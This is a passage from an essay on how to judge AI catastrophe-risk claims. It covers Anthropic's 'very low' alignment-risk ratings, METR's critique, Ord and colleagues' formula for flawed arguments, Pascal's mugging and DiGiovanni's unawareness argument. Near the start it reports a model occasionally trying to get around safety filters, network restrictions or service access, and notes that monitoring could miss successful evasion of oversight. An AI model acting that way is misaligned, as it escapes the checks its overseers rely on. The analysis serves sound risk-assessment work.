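The same system card rates Opus 5's *alignment risk* as "very low". This is the risk that a misaligned AI system that people rely on and give access to sensitive assets acts in ways that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The rating therefore covers contributing to a catastrophe, not only causing one directly. The card's executive summary gives no percentage for "very low".

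Anthropic argued mainly by comparing Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it had already rated as very low risk. It found nothing more worrying about how Opus 5 behaves or how well it can act covertly. Opus 5 also scored better than its predecessors in automated behaviour tests. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses checked. The model seemed to be trying to finish users' tasks and not to pursue aims of its own.

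That rate is not a probability of catastrophe. It could overstate the danger, because most such attempts are minor. It could also understate it, because the monitoring found no case of a model evading oversight and would be most likely to miss a successful evasion. To conclude from the rate that the risk is "very low", Anthropic needs further premises about the model's goals and what it could hide. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) drew on experience with earlier models, the incentives models face in training, and the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research.

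A conclusion of this kind can be true even if the argument for it is inadequate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed another part of the February report, on the danger that Anthropic's models might automate research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR was criticising the argument, not giving a higher estimate of the risk. If METR was right, then even if the risk was very low, readers could not know that from the report.

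With this wording, a risk can also rise without its rating changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls the risk very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, a commentary, quotes a similar qualification to the July rating, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible", which puts it below one unstated line and above another. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, which had given the risk as "low" when the full assessment gave it as "very low".

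Two months later, in August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same rating and attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

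Greater uncertainty can justify a weaker claim even if the best estimate stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that "very low" means below 0.1 percent and that Anthropic correctly estimates the risk at 0.01 percent. If the margin for error is a factor of 5, the risk could be as high as 0.05 percent, and Anthropic can know that it is very low. If Anthropic learns from the incidents that the margin is really a factor of 20, the upper end rises to 0.2 percent, and Anthropic can know only that the risk is below some higher line. The incidents may also have raised the estimate, and without numbers an outsider can't tell how much each effect contributed to the weaker claim.

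The system cards rate particular models, and Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication. Neither covers other companies' models or ones that nobody has built yet. Hubinger, one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report, later put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate is consistent with the report's "very low" rating, because most of the danger he had in mind could come from future systems.

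### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument that a risk is very low may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what this means for very small probabilities. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, its authors have estimated how probable the catastrophe is *if their argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

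P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

If there is a one-in-a-thousand probability that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand probability of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's figure, even to zero, would still leave a probability of about one in a million. The same applies to a physicist's remark, reported in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), that the probability of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, causing a black-hole disaster was less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

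One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic figure for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for an earlier American accelerator. The analysis took about 30 steps and put the risk from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 probability of containing an error, the probability of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

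Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in that accelerator's safety case five years after it started running. The case relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only have observed a planet that survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula also needs the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

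AI developers' safety arguments can fail in more mundane ways. Anthropic relies partly on filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A risk estimate from those months that assumed the filters covered every conversation would have started from a false premise, however good the rest of the calculation.

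A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion if either is sound and one in a thousand if neither is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues commended the LHC's safety analysis for combining three arguments in this way, although they thought it still needed further work.

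Flaws in an argument matter much less for claims that a risk is *above* a low line. Suppose an argument gives a 5 percent risk of AI catastrophe but has a 30 percent probability of being seriously flawed. If the risk is 1 percent when the argument is flawed, the total is 3.8 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the total is 9.5 percent. Even if the risk is zero when the argument is flawed, the total is 3.5 percent, well above a line of 0.1 percent.

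A follower of Williamson could object to how Ord and colleagues use their formula. If knowledge counts as evidence, then P(not A) is zero for a physicist who knows that the argument is sound, so the evidential probability of catastrophe for her is one in a billion. But as with the checked list of 500 historical claims, she may know that every step of a 30-step argument is right and be unable to tell that she knows it. A government reading her report will usually know less about the argument than she does, and the formula still applies for the government.

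### Far-fetched dangers

Even if no argument can reduce a risk to zero, people need not worry about everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues report the concern that their reasoning would forbid dropping one. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving no reason to avoid dropping the pencil.

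This reply explains why nobody needs to act on the danger, but estimating how small the danger is requires the formula. The argument that pencils are safe may well have a one-in-a-thousand probability of being flawed, but even if it is flawed, there is almost no reason to expect a catastrophe. If P(X given not A) is 10⁻¹⁵, the total is only about 10⁻¹⁸. So the possibility of a flawed argument makes a danger worth considering only when a catastrophe would be reasonably likely if the argument for safety failed. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have "very little idea" how likely a catastrophe would be in that case for the LHC.

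The cancelling reply works less well when someone describes a one-sided danger. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens an unimaginably large harm unless you hand over your wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the harm is large enough, even a tiny probability that it's real seems to make paying worthwhile. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this as an objection to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to be worth taking seriously. It answers that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

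But people can claim a large probability for anything, including the mugger's threat. To set AI apart, someone would have to *know* that its risk is above a line that the mugger's threat does not reach, though they would not have to know the risk precisely. If the line is one in a million and the risk is 5 percent, a margin for error of a factor of 10,000 is narrow enough.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

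Even a margin that wide may be too narrow if people have overlooked most of what could happen, a problem Anthony DiGiovanni calls *unawareness*. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that people cannot conceive of many of the futures that bear on their decisions, and cannot trust their intuitions to allow for those futures precisely enough. He concludes that someone who cares impartially about all the consequences of their actions can't say which of two strategies has better consequences, and should suspend judgment.

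DiGiovanni's argument is about the total value of a strategy's consequences and not the probability of a single event. It can be adapted to an estimate of AI risk, however. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the future is of a kind the analyst has considered, and u the probability that it is of some other kind. Since the risk in those other futures could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the total risk lies between

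(1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u.

If r is 5 percent and u is 20 percent, the total is between 4 and 24 percent. If the analyst has no idea how large u is, the total could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and further evidence about the futures they have considered won't narrow the range, much as in Rinard's example of the urn. The analyst then wouldn't even know whether the risk is above 0.1 percent.

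If the analyst can put some limit on u, it is much easier to know that the risk is above a low line than that it is below a higher one. With r at 5 percent, the total could exceed 25 percent once u exceeds about 21 percent, but it stays above 1 percent as long as u is below 80 percent. So an analyst who is right about r, and who knows that the futures they have considered have a combined probability of more than 20 percent, can still know that the risk is above 1 percent.

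The dispute is then about whether anyone can know that much about possibilities they haven't thought of. DiGiovanni allows people to trust their judgment where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. That exception covers bridge engineers, but it is hard to apply to AI catastrophe, for which Narayanan and Kapoor found no comparable cases or dependable theory.

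In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (June 2026) summarized his argument and asked for criticism. In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered cash prizes for the best replies, including up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. One entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, addresses DiGiovanni's premise that preferring one strategy to another requires reason to expect that an idealized agent who could add up all the consequences would judge it better. The entry points out that people can have indirect evidence about what such an agent would conclude without adding up the consequences themselves.

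Other critics can accept that nobody should assign a precise value to a strategy and still think that people shouldn't give up on comparing strategies. Magoo doesn't know the exact height of either of two trees, but he may know that one is taller. DiGiovanni and these critics disagree about whether unforeseen consequences make the value of each strategy only slightly uncertain, or so uncertain that people can't compare them.

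The indirect approach suggests a way to investigate u. Researchers could take old forecasts of new technologies and count how often the actual outcome was one the forecasters had not listed. They could also ask people to estimate the risk from AI, show them possibilities they had missed, and see how far their estimates move. If the estimates rarely moved by more than a factor of 3, it would be reasonable to think that further surprises would not usually move them much more than that. DiGiovanni could object that the experiment can use only possibilities somebody has already thought of, and the ones nobody has thought of may be quite different.
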